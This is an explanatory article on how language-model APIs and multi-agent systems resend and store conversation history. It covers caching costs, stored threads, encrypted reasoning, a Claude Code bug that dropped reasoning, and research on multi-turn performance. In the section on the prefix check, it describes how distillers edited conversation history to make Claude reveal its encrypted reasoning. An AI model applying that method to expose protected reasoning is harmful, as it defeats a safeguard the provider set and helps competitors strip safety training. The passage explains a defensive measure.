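# How language-model agents share and accumulate conversation history, and what it does to their behaviour

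## How a model without memory is given a conversation

A large language model is a program that takes text and continues it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude put a language model behind an interface that looks like a conversation. The model keeps nothing between replies, though most users suppose it remembers what they typed earlier. Each time it has to answer, ordinary software supplies it with the whole conversation again.

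Agents work the same way. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It calls tools, such as a web search or a command line, and the results go into its record of the conversation, which grows with every step. Several agents can work together by reading all or part of the same record. Anthropic reports on its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* that in its own tests this model could coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, and sometimes more than a thousand. The contents of the record, and how much of it each model reads, affect both what these systems cost and how they behave.

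### Tokens, the context window and the stateless call

Models read and write text in tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word. *Chat Completions API*, a workshop guide for programmers, gives a rule of thumb of roughly four characters per token in English. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request, counting both the input and the output, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. A million tokens is roughly 700,000 English words.

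Developers reach these models through an API, an interface for programs. A program on the developer's side, the client, sends a request over the internet and receives a reply. OpenAI, in *Conversation state*, describes each request as "independent and stateless", which means that the model answers from the text in that request alone. If a user has been asking about travel to Japan and the client sends only the new question, "And in winter?", the model has those three words to work with and no Japan. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* spells out the practical consequence for developers: by default, they send the full history every time. (Both companies can also keep the history on their own servers, but the model still needs it as input.)

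### One request, step by step

Anthropic's guide gives a very short example. The client sends a list containing one message, "Hello, Claude", labelled "user", and the model replies "Hello!". To continue, the client sends a list of three messages: the greeting, the reply labelled "assistant", and a new user message asking for a description of language models. The first request had 12 input tokens and the second had 30. The answer to the second was 309 tokens long, so a third request would contain about 340 tokens before the user's next message was added.

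These role labels indicate to the model who is supposed to have written each message. OpenAI (2025) defines five in its description of the format used by its gpt-oss models. "System" covers general settings such as the current date, and "developer" covers the instructions of whoever built the application, though many interfaces merge the two into one system prompt. "User" and "assistant" mark the two sides of the conversation, and "tool" marks the output of a tool. When instructions conflict, the model should give priority to system messages, then developer, user, assistant and tool messages, in that order.

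A language model can only continue a sequence of tokens, so software on the server first has to convert the list of messages into one. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, each model comes with a template for writing the list as a single string, in which special marker tokens show where a message begins or ends and which role it has. (The markers are presumably why two words of greeting came to 12 tokens.) After the last message, many templates add a marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The markers are a convention that each model learns in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong set.

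The model then writes one token after another until it produces a token that means "stop". The server turns the tokens back into text and returns it. The client appends the text to its list as an assistant message. When the user replies, the client appends the reply and sends the whole list again.

The client assigns the role label that identifies a message's author, and nothing in the wording of an ordinary message can confirm that the label is correct. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that they can write such messages themselves. In the guide's second request, for example, a developer wrote the assistant message "Hello!"

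### The same loop with a tool

A chat model becomes an agent when the client adds one more step to this loop. In the OpenAI document's example, the developer message describes a function that returns the weather for a given place, and the user asks about San Francisco. The model first writes in its reasoning that it needs the weather function. It then writes a message addressed to the function, with the city's name in machine-readable form, and ends it with a stop token that means "call".

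At this point the model has only written a request, which the client has to carry out. The client runs the function, gets back "sunny" and a temperature of 20, and appends this to the log as a tool message. It then sends the entire log again, including the line of reasoning. The model can now answer because the temperature is part of its input.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same procedure in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model issues a command to print the file. The next request repeats everything in the previous one and adds the model's reasoning, the command, and the file's contents. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call. Bolin calls everything from the user's message to that final reply one turn, and notes that an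 agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Because each round of the loop sends the whole log again, a one-sentence request may cause as much rereading as a very long chat.

### What the rereading costs

Suppose the system prompt has *s* tokens, and each request adds *m* new tokens to the log: the model's last reply or tool call, plus whatever the user or the tool returned. Request number *k* then reads *s* + *k·m* tokens. Over *n* requests the total is

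*n·s* + *m·n*(*n* + 1)/2

Suppose the system prompt is 2,000 tokens long and each of 50 requests adds 1,000 new tokens. The log ends at 52,000 tokens, but the input over all the requests totals 1,375,000, of which 100,000 come from the system prompt and 1,275,000 from the messages. The total input grows with the square of the number of requests, while the log grows linearly.

Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data Codex sends grows quadratically over a conversation. OpenAI could avoid this by storing earlier responses, but Codex keeps its requests stateless, partly to serve customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data. He adds that network traffic uses few resources compared with running the model, so the engineers focus on reducing the resources needed to run it.

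Prompt caching is their main way of doing this. As a model processes a token, it computes intermediate values that let it refer back to that token later. OpenAI explains in its guide to caching that the cache holds these values, not the text. The values for any token depend on all the tokens before it, so the server can reuse them only if the beginning of the new request matches the old one exactly. A log that grows only at its end meets this condition, so the server reuses the stored values for everything it has already processed and computes only the new part.

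Caching changes the price of the model's input but not its length. The model still works from the whole log, and according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* the response is identical to the one it would give without the cache. In December 2026 Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Processing new tokens and storing them for five minutes costs $10 per million, and reading them back from the cache costs $0.20 per million.

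In the example, 50 requests without caching cost $11.00 in input. With caching, the server stores the 52,000 tokens once, for $0.52, and reads the other 1,323,000 from the cache, for $0.26. The total is $0.78, about a fourteenth of the cost without caching. The table extends the example to other lengths. It leaves out the model's output, which costs the same either way, and assumes that the cache is intact for every request.

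| Requests | Final log (tokens) | Total input (tokens) | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 75,000 | $0.60 | $0.13 |
| 50 | 52,000 | 1,375,000 | $11.00 | $0.78 |
| 100 | 102,000 | 5,250,000 | $42.00 | $2.05 |
| 200 | 202,000 | 20,500,000 | $164.00 | $6.08 |

Caching cuts the quadratic part of the bill to a fortieth but does not remove it. After about 100 requests, cache reads have cost as much as writes, and after 200 they make up two thirds of the total. Different prices change the number of requests at which reads overtake writes, but the pattern is the same. On most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary rate for a write and 0.1 times for a read, so caching saves money the first time a request reuses a prefix.

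The saving is also easily lost. Anthropic's cache expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it. If the user in the example waits longer than that before sending the last message, the server has to process all 52,000 tokens again, and the request costs 52 cents instead of 2. A change near the beginning of the log has the same effect. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, a guide to the company's coding agent, warns that switching models mid-session means reprocessing the entire history, and that replacing old messages with a summary (compaction) discards the cached conversation. Codex once lost cache hits because it listed its tools in an inconsistent order.

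Engineers have responded by leaving the existing log unchanged wherever they can. Bolin explains that when a Codex user moves to a different working directory, the client appends a message naming the new directory and leaves the earlier message as it was. The model's input then contains both messages, and the model has to infer that the later one replaces the earlier. Caching doesn't affect how a model processes a given log, but it gives developers a financial reason to keep outdated statements in it.

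### Adding a second agent

A conversation between two agents consists of two separate series of stateless calls, which may use the same model with different system prompts. The client keeps a message list for each agent and labels that agent's own messages "assistant", so the same message has a different label in each list. The table shows a four-message exchange in which agent A asks agent B for help with a software test. The client's opening instruction appears only in A's list.

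| Text | Author | Role in A's list | Role in B's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask B why the date test fails." | client | user | (absent) |
| "The date test fails. Any idea why?" | A | assistant | user |
| "Which date does it use?" | B | user | assistant |
| "29 February 2027." | A | assistant | user |
| "2027 is not a leap year. The test is wrong." | B | user | assistant |

Each of the last two columns, read from top to bottom, is an ordinary conversation between a user and an assistant, which is the format these models were trained on. Anthropic trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, and according to Hugging Face, most models do not support several assistant messages in a row.

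If the client skipped the swap and copied A's messages into B's list as "assistant", the list would end with an assistant message when B's first turn came. Hugging Face's standard text-generation software treats such a message as an unfinished reply and has the model continue it, so B would extend A's question instead of answering it. Anthropic's interface returns an error instead for every model since the Claude 4.5 generation. Even if the request went through, B's input would label A's statements as B's own.

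Because of the swap, A's words carry the same label in B's list as instructions from a human user. In OpenAI's order of precedence, that label outranks both B's own earlier replies and anything a tool returns. To have B treat A's words as information rather than orders, a client can deliver them as a tool result, which ranks lowest. With three or more agents, the labels no longer identify the speakers, because everyone except the agent about to write is "user", so the client has to put names in the text of the messages.

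### The price of one shared log

The simplest way to coordinate a group is to let every agent read everything. Suppose four agents share one log, and each writes ten 500-token messages after a 500-token task description. The agent writing the first message reads 500 tokens, the next reads 1,000, and the one writing the fortieth reads 20,000. Excluding system prompts, the agents read a total of 500 × (40 × 41)/2, or 410,000 tokens, though the final log is only 20,500 tokens long. If each agent worked alone with its own log of ten messages, the four would read 110,000 tokens in total. Doubling the group to eight raises the total for the shared log to 1,620,000 tokens, because each additional agent adds messages that all the others have to read.

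Caching helps less here than it did with a single agent. Each agent has its own system prompt and arrangement of role labels, so the four token sequences differ from the start and the server can't reuse what it stored for A when processing B's requests. At the Fable 5.2 prices, the 410,000 tokens cost $3.28 without caching and about 84 cents with it. That is a saving of roughly three quarters, compared with over nine tenths for the single agent with 50 requests. A client can recover most of the difference by writing the shared log identically for all the agents, as plain text with speakers' names, and putting each agent's own instructions after it. The agents then lose the benefit of the role labels, since their own earlier words appear in a transcript instead of in assistant messages.

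For very large groups, the context window limits a shared log before price does. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of one million tokens for Anthropic's models, which is room for 2,000 messages of 500 tokens. A thousand agents sharing one log would fill the window after two messages each.

Developers therefore have to choose how much of one agent's history another agent receives, and the client can pass it on in four ways. It can send the whole log, in which case the developer pays for the receiving agent to read every token. It can send a summary, which is shorter but contains only what its author chose to keep. It can send a single message, such as a task description or a finished result, without the history behind it. Or it can put the material in a shared store, such as a database, file repository or forum, where each agent can look things up as needed.

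## Who keeps the history: the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces

In the basic loop, the client keeps the log and sends all of it with every request. OpenAI and Anthropic can now store the conversation on their servers between requests, so the client sends only what is new. Before letting one of their latest models reuse its old reasoning, both companies also check whether the client has altered the earlier part of the log. The model still reads the whole conversation on every request, and developers still pay for that.

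### OpenAI: from a list of messages to a stored chain

OpenAI's first language-model interface took a prompt and continued it. After ChatGPT, the company built Chat Completions, in a single weekend according to *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025). It introduced the list of messages with role labels, which the client keeps and resends.

In 2025 OpenAI released a successor, the Responses API, which it now recommends for all new projects. Each reply comes with an identifier. To continue the conversation, the client can put that identifier in the `previous_response_id` field and send only the new message, and the server retrieves the earlier messages. In the Japan example, the client would send only "And in winter?" and the identifier. Two requests can also continue from the same response, which splits the conversation into two branches.

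OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, though developers can turn this off. Its Conversations API gives each conversation a permanent identifier and stores messages, tool calls and tool results under it without the 30-day limit. OpenAI says a program can return to the same conversation from different sessions, devices or jobs, so several processes could use a conversation as a shared log.

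None of this shortens the model's input. OpenAI warns in its guide to moving from Chat Completions that it still bills all the earlier tokens in a chain as input. In the earlier example of 50 requests, the client would upload at most 52,000 tokens in total, but OpenAI would count 1,375,000 input tokens.

The server keeps a developer message from the start of the conversation in the chain, but it applies the contents of the separate `instructions` field only to the request that included them. If the developer forgets to send those instructions again, the model receives the full conversation without them.

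### Why OpenAI wanted to keep the reasoning

The Responses API also keeps a model's reasoning after each call and supplies it again at the next. Chat Completions discards the reasoning a model writes before it answers or calls a tool, so at the next step the model can read its earlier answers and tool calls but not the reasoning behind them. Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, a test of agents that serve simulated customers, when developers ran it through the Responses API, and they attribute the whole gain to preserved reasoning. On SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, OpenAI found a 3% improvement with the same prompt and setup. OpenAI published both figures while urging developers to switch, but they are the closest thing available to a measurement of how much preserved reasoning helps at later steps.

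OpenAI also reports that requests through the new interface make 40 to 80% better use of the cache. It does not explain why, but probably when reasoning drops out of the log between two calls, the second call no longer matches the cached prefix.

A client could in principle save the model's reasoning and send it back, as it does with everything else, but OpenAI doesn't show clients the raw text. According to Coffey and Mital, OpenAI withholds it because it may contain hallucinations or harmful content that the final answer would not, and because exposing it would help competitors. They also quote the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants to monitor models by reading their reasoning. He argues that OpenAI therefore must not train the reasoning to comply with its policies, which makes the company unwilling to show it to users.

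The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues, less charitably, in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API* that the interface exists to help OpenAI hide reasoning traces. He has a point, since preserving reasoning would not require a new interface if clients could read it. But OpenAI doesn't need to store the conversation to hide the reasoning. For customers who do not allow storage, the server returns the reasoning in encrypted form. The client keeps the encrypted items in its log and sends them back, and the server decrypts them in memory, uses them for the next response and discards them. A client that keeps its requests stateless, as Codex does, can therefore give the model its earlier reasoning even though the client can't read it.

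Developers can still use Chat Completions, but it has become a poor choice for agents. Starting with GPT-5.4, models can call tools through it only with reasoning switched off, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol require the Responses API for any tool calling. The Assistants API, an earlier interface for agents, never caught on, and OpenAI shut it down on 26 August 2026.

### Anthropic's message threads

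Anthropic stayed with full resending for longer. On 2 November 2026 it released a public beta of message threads, a feature for agents that make many requests in quick succession. According to Anthropic's *Make long-running agents faster with message threads* (2026), the first request contains the full conversation and starts a thread. Each later request contains only the new messages and the ID of the previous response. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Claude API* that later requests also leave out the system prompt and tool definitions, because the thread carries them over from the first request. Settings such as the model stay fixed throughout the thread.

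Anthropic keeps the thread encrypted in memory and doesn't write it to disk. The thread expires five minutes after its last request. If the client tries to continue it after that, the server returns an error. The client then has to start a new thread by resending the full conversation, so it still needs to keep a complete copy.

Threads make agents faster because the server no longer has to receive, check and tokenize the entire history at every step of an agent's work. In Claude Code, where threads are on by default for most users, the median wait for the first token of a reply fell by about 35% for requests of 500,000 to a million tokens. Token use stays the same, because the model still reads the full conversation on every turn.

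A thread is also different from the prompt cache, although both can lapse after five minutes. With a thread, the client does not have to resend the conversation, but the server still has to process it again unless it is cached. Cornelißen points out that starting a thread does not turn caching on, so a developer who used only threads would get faster responses but still pay full price.

| Interface | What the client sends after the first request | Where the history is between requests |
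|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | the whole log | with the client |
| OpenAI, `previous_response_id` | new messages and an identifier | with OpenAI, for 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, Conversations API | new messages and an identifier | with OpenAI, without the 30-day limit |
| Anthropic, ordinary requests | the whole log | with the client |
| Anthropic, message threads | new messages and an identifier | with the client, and with Anthropic until five minutes after the last request |

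### Preserved thinking and the prefix check

Anthropic's models also write reasoning before they reply, and the API returns it to the client in thinking blocks. The readable part of a block is at most a summary, and on some models it is empty. The full reasoning is in an encrypted signature that only Anthropic can decode. The client stores these blocks in its log and sends them back with the rest of the conversation, so the model can build on its earlier reasoning.

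Since 2026 Anthropic has required everything before a thinking block, including the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages, to be the same as when the model wrote that block. The API verifies this with what Anthropic calls the prefix check. According to *Preserved thinking*, an article in Anthropic's help centre, the check applies to Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 for API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 it applies to every account.

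Suppose a log consists of a system prompt, a user's question, a thinking block, a tool call, the tool's result, a second thinking block and a reply. If the client rewrites the tool's result, the second thinking block becomes invalid, but the first remains valid because nothing before it has changed. If the client rewrites the system prompt, both become invalid.

By default, a request that contains an invalid block fails with a message that the block "is bound to a different conversation". Resending the request doesn't help, and neither does correcting the client's code if the stored log already contains the edit. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, the developer can continue either by removing the invalid block and every thinking block after it, or by choosing a setting that makes the server drop invalid blocks. Either way, the model continues without that reasoning and may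 use many more output tokens as a result. Anthropic recommends the setting only as a stopgap.

Clients fail the check in several common ways. Some rebuild the system prompt for each request, for example to update the date, or change the set of tools partway through a task. Others insert a reminder for one turn and delete it afterwards. A client that does its own compaction may replace older messages with a summary and keep the most recent turns word for word, so the thinking blocks in those turns follow the summary instead of the original messages. On Fable 5.2, a client can fail the check without editing anything if an outside server that supplies some of its tools changes its tool list and the developer has not pinned it.

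The remedy for most of these problems is to add to the log and never edit it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers to change a system prompt only in new conversations, and to put any new instruction for an existing conversation in its newest turn. So a company that rewrites its assistant's instructions can't simply resume existing conversations under the new text.

Clients can now send temporary reminders as a special kind of system message. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, the client marks the message as temporary and leaves it in the log. The server shows it to the model for one turn and then omits it from the input. The check still succeeds because the client's log has not changed, but the log contains text that the model no longer reads.

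Prompt caching already gave developers a financial reason to leave old statements in place. The prefix check adds another reason, because changing them can cause an error or lose reasoning. When a password, personal data or injected text should be removed from the history, Anthropic tells developers to delete every later thinking block as well.

Anthropic introduced the check to hinder distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. AI companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how competitors can also use distillation to acquire another company's capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Reasoning is especially valuable for this, which is why Anthropic encrypts it. But the server has to decrypt a thinking block to give it to the model, so a user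 could edit the messages before the block to get Claude to print the reasoning in its visible reply. Anthropic says that distillers did this with thousands of fake accounts, and that models trained this way may gain Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. It acknowledges that editing history also has legitimate uses.

Only the thinking blocks have a signature that the server can verify. A developer can still remove all of them and edit or invent everything else in the log, so the check does not make the log a trustworthy record.

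OpenAI has made a similar change. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, starting with that model generation, the Responses API drops reasoning items if the client has edited the earlier conversation, and also after certain changes of model, end user or organization. OpenAI warns that dropping them can make answers worse and that the model may use extra tokens repeating earlier work.

### Which models can read whose reasoning

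Which models can read a thinking block also depends on which model wrote it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks and those of other Claude models, including Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. No other model can read theirs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Opus 5.5 also can't read Fable 5.1's blocks. Every Claude model can read blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models.

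So reasoning mostly passes from weaker models to stronger ones. Anthropic restricts the transfer of reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards, again to obstruct distillation. For several recent models, including Fable 5.2, a thinking block is also readable only in the account that produced it or a linked one. Anthropic says this is meant to protect private information in thinking blocks, which may go unnoticed in a shared or leaked transcript because the blocks are encrypted. It also wants to prevent distillers whose accounts it has banned from continuing with the same transcripts elsewhere.

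Changing models does not cause an error. The server leaves out the reasoning blocks that the new model can't read and doesn't charge for them. Anthropic's documentation page *Preserved thinking* describes a conversation that moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 and back. Opus 5.5 answers without Fable 5.1's reasoning, but Fable 5.1 can read its old blocks when it takes over again, because the client's log still contains them. The reasoning is permanently lost only if the client has deleted the blocks. Anthropic therefore tells developers to keep one history and send all of it to whichever model is next.

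Even sending the whole log, the most complete way to hand work from one agent to another, may therefore leave out some of the information the first agent had. Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 spends an hour looking for a software bug and, in its reasoning, rejects two explanations that it never mentions in a message. If the client then gives the log to Opus 5.5, the new model gets every command, result and message but not the rejected explanations, and it may well try them again. When Opus 5.5 hands over to Fable 5.2, the log also carries the reasoning, as long as both agents use the same or linked accounts and the client has not edited the log. A handoff between different companies' models can transfer only the visible part of the log. To preserve the first agent's reasons, a developer has to have it write them in an ordinary message before the switch.

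The developer may not know that the model has changed. Some applications use a router, software that picks a model for each request. Developers can also set up a fallback, so that when Fable 5.2's safety filters decline a request, the server retries it with Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Neither Opus model can read Fable 5.2's reasoning. Researchers have directly tested how models behave when they take over a log whose reasoning they can't read.

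### When Claude Code lost its reasoning

For two weeks in the spring of 2026, a fault in Claude Code removed old reasoning from some users' sessions but did not change the visible log. Anthropic describes how it happened in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

The fault began as an attempt to save time and money. When a user returns to a session after a long break, the cache has expired and the next request is expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* gives an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team: a user returns after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens, and the next message uses up a significant part of their allowance. (At the December price of Fable 5.2, storing that many tokens again costs $9, and reading them from an intact cache costs 18 cents.) Anthropic decided that after an idle hour Claude Code should clear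 the old thinking once, to shorten the expensive request, and then resume sending the full reasoning history.

The company released this change on 26 March with a bug. Once a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code told the server to discard all but the most recent block of reasoning on every later request, instead of just the first. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that started a new turn, and Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current work.

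As Claude kept working, its earlier messages, edits and tool calls stayed in the log, but it had less and less information about why it had made them. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Some also reported reaching their usage limits unexpectedly fast, which Anthropic believes had the same cause. Removing thinking blocks was meant to make one request cheaper, but it changed the beginning of every request that followed, so the cache could not be used and those requests cost more.

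The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions left idle for over an hour, which tests don't usually cover. Two unrelated changes also hid it. One was an internal experiment with message queues. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

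The prefix check, which came later, would probably not have caught it either, because the server did the clearing at Claude Code's request. Anthropic says that server-side editing of this kind never triggers the error.

These symptoms would be expected in an agent that can see its past actions but not its reasons for them. If an agent reads a file and decides it is irrelevant, its history shows that it read the file but doesn't include the decision unless the agent wrote it in a message. The agent may therefore read the file again. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 without any change to the models themselves, so the difference in behaviour came from the input the software gave them.

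The size of the effect is much harder to determine, because Anthropic made two other changes in the same period that also lowered quality. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code defaulted to medium reasoning effort instead of high. This period included all but the last three days of the clearing bug, and users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. From 16 to 20 April, after the bug was gone, an instruction to keep replies short reduced scores by 3% on one of Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for the missing reasoning. In an independent audit summarized by InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort and lost reasoning could each have caused these changes.

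OpenAI's comparisons are cleaner, and they show modest gains of 3 and 5% from its new interface. The difference may be larger for an agent like Claude Code, whose sessions can run to hundreds of requests, because it has many more earlier decisions to lose track of.

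## One task told at once or over many messages

People often begin with a vague request and add details in later messages. The client resends the whole log each time, so by the last message the model's input contains every detail. Even so, models have given much worse answers in such conversations than when they got the same details in a single message.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference between giving a model a task all at once and giving it over many messages. The revised version (2026) won a best paper award at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

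### Cutting an instruction into pieces

The researchers took instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces they call shards. In one school maths problem, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get to 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. The first of the problem's five shards is only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four add that his opponent is his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

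GPT-4o proposed how to split each instruction into pieces. The first piece always states the goal, and the rest have to make sense in any order. The researchers ran the original instruction, a list of its pieces and a shuffled list ten times each, and discarded the instruction if either list scored below 80% of the original's score. Two of the researchers then checked the remaining instructions by hand.

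GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It has all the pieces of the instruction and reveals at most one per message, choosing whichever fits the conversation and rephrasing it slightly. The tested model isn't told that more information will follow. The software scores each answer the model gives, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. The best answer counts, so a model gets several attempts at a split instruction but only one at a whole instruction.

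As a control, the researchers also sent all the pieces together in one message, as a bulleted list. If splitting the instruction lost information or made the wording confusing, scores would fall in this control too.

### How far the scores fell

The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about 20 documents with citations. Each had 90 to 120 instructions. The researchers tested 15 models from eight families and ran every instruction ten times in each condition. This produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000.

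Every model did worse on every task when the user revealed the instruction gradually, scoring on average 39% lower than with the full instruction. In the control, models kept about 95% of their full-instruction score, so the new wording explains little of the loss. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study. Scores are out of 100, but captions and summaries are scored differently from the other tasks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

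| Task | Full instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Stronger models lost about the same share of their scores as weaker ones. Reasoning before each reply did not help either. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64% and 61% of their scores. Their replies were a third longer than the other models', and Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later treats as the user's requirements.

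In an extra task, two models translated German documents just as well when the text arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived all at once. A translator can handle most sentences separately, but one new condition in a database query may change the entire query. Splitting a task over several messages therefore seems to lower performance only when later details change work the model has already done.

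### Lost ability or lost reliability

The researchers ran each instruction ten times, which let them check whether models had become less able or less consistent. They call the 90th percentile of the ten scores "aptitude", which estimates how well the model does in a good run. "Unreliability" is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one.

Suppose a model averages 60 out of 100 on ten problems. If it solves six of them every time and the other four never, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it instead solves nine of them, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten, its average is still about 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

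The actual results were closer to the second case. Splitting the instructions over several messages lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. With split instructions, good and bad runs of the same problem scored about 50 points apart.

The measure is coarse because four of the six tasks are pass or fail. On those, a problem that the model solves in six runs out of ten gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If splitting the instruction simply made failure more likely on every problem, nearly all of the drop in performance would count as lost reliability. The figures do show that models could still solve most of the problems some of the time, which makes it worthwhile to start again in a new conversation.

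Developers can remove almost all randomness from a model's choice of words by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. This reduced GPT-4o's unreliability to about 3 points when it received the full instructions at once, but unreliability stayed at about 30 points when the instructions were split across messages. Small rounding differences in the hardware can still change a token, and one different token early in a conversation may change everything after it.

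A few messages are enough to make a model less reliable. The researchers tested 31 instructions split into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight, so more than half of the increase came between one piece and two.

### How an early guess spoils an answer

In one of the simulated conversations, the user asks Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for the total calories in Andrew's pastries before saying what the pastries are. The model assumes there are four kinds, including a chocolate croissant with 250 calories and a raspberry mille-feuille with 320, and starts adding up the calories without asking what the pastries are.

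In the second message, the user mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls. The model adds them to its list as a fifth kind and guesses 85 calories each. In the third, the user mentions 300 mini blueberry muffins, which the model adds as a sixth kind at 120 calories each. When the user explains that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, the model works out the calories for mini versions of the croissant and the other pastries it made up.

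The last two messages give the calories of a normal cinnamon roll, 600, and a normal muffin, 450. After the first, the model correctly calculates 200 × 200 = 40,000 calories for the rolls. After the second, it correctly calculates 300 × 150 = 45,000 for the muffins, but gives that as its answer instead of the total, 85,000. Both subtotals are in the log, but by this point the model is updating entries in its own list and no longer adds them together.

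This was among the weakest models in the study, and one transcript isn't enough to prove that the invented pastries caused the mistake. But the wider results fit that explanation. In the programming and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Part of that gap may exist because some problems are harder and also prompt earlier guesses. Answers also grew longer as conversations went on. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a full instruction, probably because they still contained code for earlier guesses. Researchers have since directly tested the influence of a model's own replies by removing them from the log.

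### Repeating what the user said

If the difficulty lies in gathering facts from scattered messages, repeating them should help. Laban and colleagues tried two ways to repeat them on the four pass-or-fail tasks. In the first, the user ends the conversation with a recap that tells the model its earlier answers were wrong, lists all the pieces and asks it to try again. In the second, every new message also repeats all the earlier pieces.

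GPT-4o scored 93.0 with full instructions and 59.1 with split ones. The recap raised the split score to 76.6, recovering about half of the loss, while repetition in every message raised it to 65.3, recovering less than a fifth. GPT-4o-mini recovered 44% of its loss with the recap and 31% with repetition. However, the recap is less practical, because there is no way to tell in advance which of a real user's messages will be the last.

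The recap result is the study's best evidence that the conversation history itself lowers performance. The final message listed essentially the same facts as the control, but in the simulated user's wording. GPT-4o scored 90.9 on the control and 14 points lower with the recap, even though it had already made several attempts. The rewording and the remark that its answers were wrong may explain part of the gap, but the largest difference between the two inputs was the conversation before the list.

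The researchers also tried a warning in the system prompt that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask questions. This raised GPT-4o's average by only one point. They advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and to paste the result into a new conversation, so that the new log contains the requirements without the failed attempts.

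### Models of 2026

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), which shares two authors with the original study, describes a related experiment on newer models. The simulated users reveal facts gradually, but they also revise details (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York) and switch tasks (from finding a restaurant to booking it). Each kind of change occurs twice in a conversation, and only the answer to the final message counts. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-5.5 solved.

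| Test | Everything in one message | Facts revealed gradually | Details revised | Task switched | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99 | 96 | 97 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80 | 76 | 77 | 65 | 71 |
| Search | 65 | 46 | 61 | 62 | 57 |
| Software bugs | 86 | 80 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

The second column of figures comes closest to the 2025 experiment, and the gap there has narrowed for maths and databases. GPT-4.1 lost 21 points in maths and 47 in database queries, while GPT-5.5 lost 3 and 4. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.5's conversations had only three user messages and its database problems came from a different benchmark. But in 2025 splitting an instruction in two was enough to make GPT-4o unreliable, so shorter conversations probably don't explain the whole improvement.

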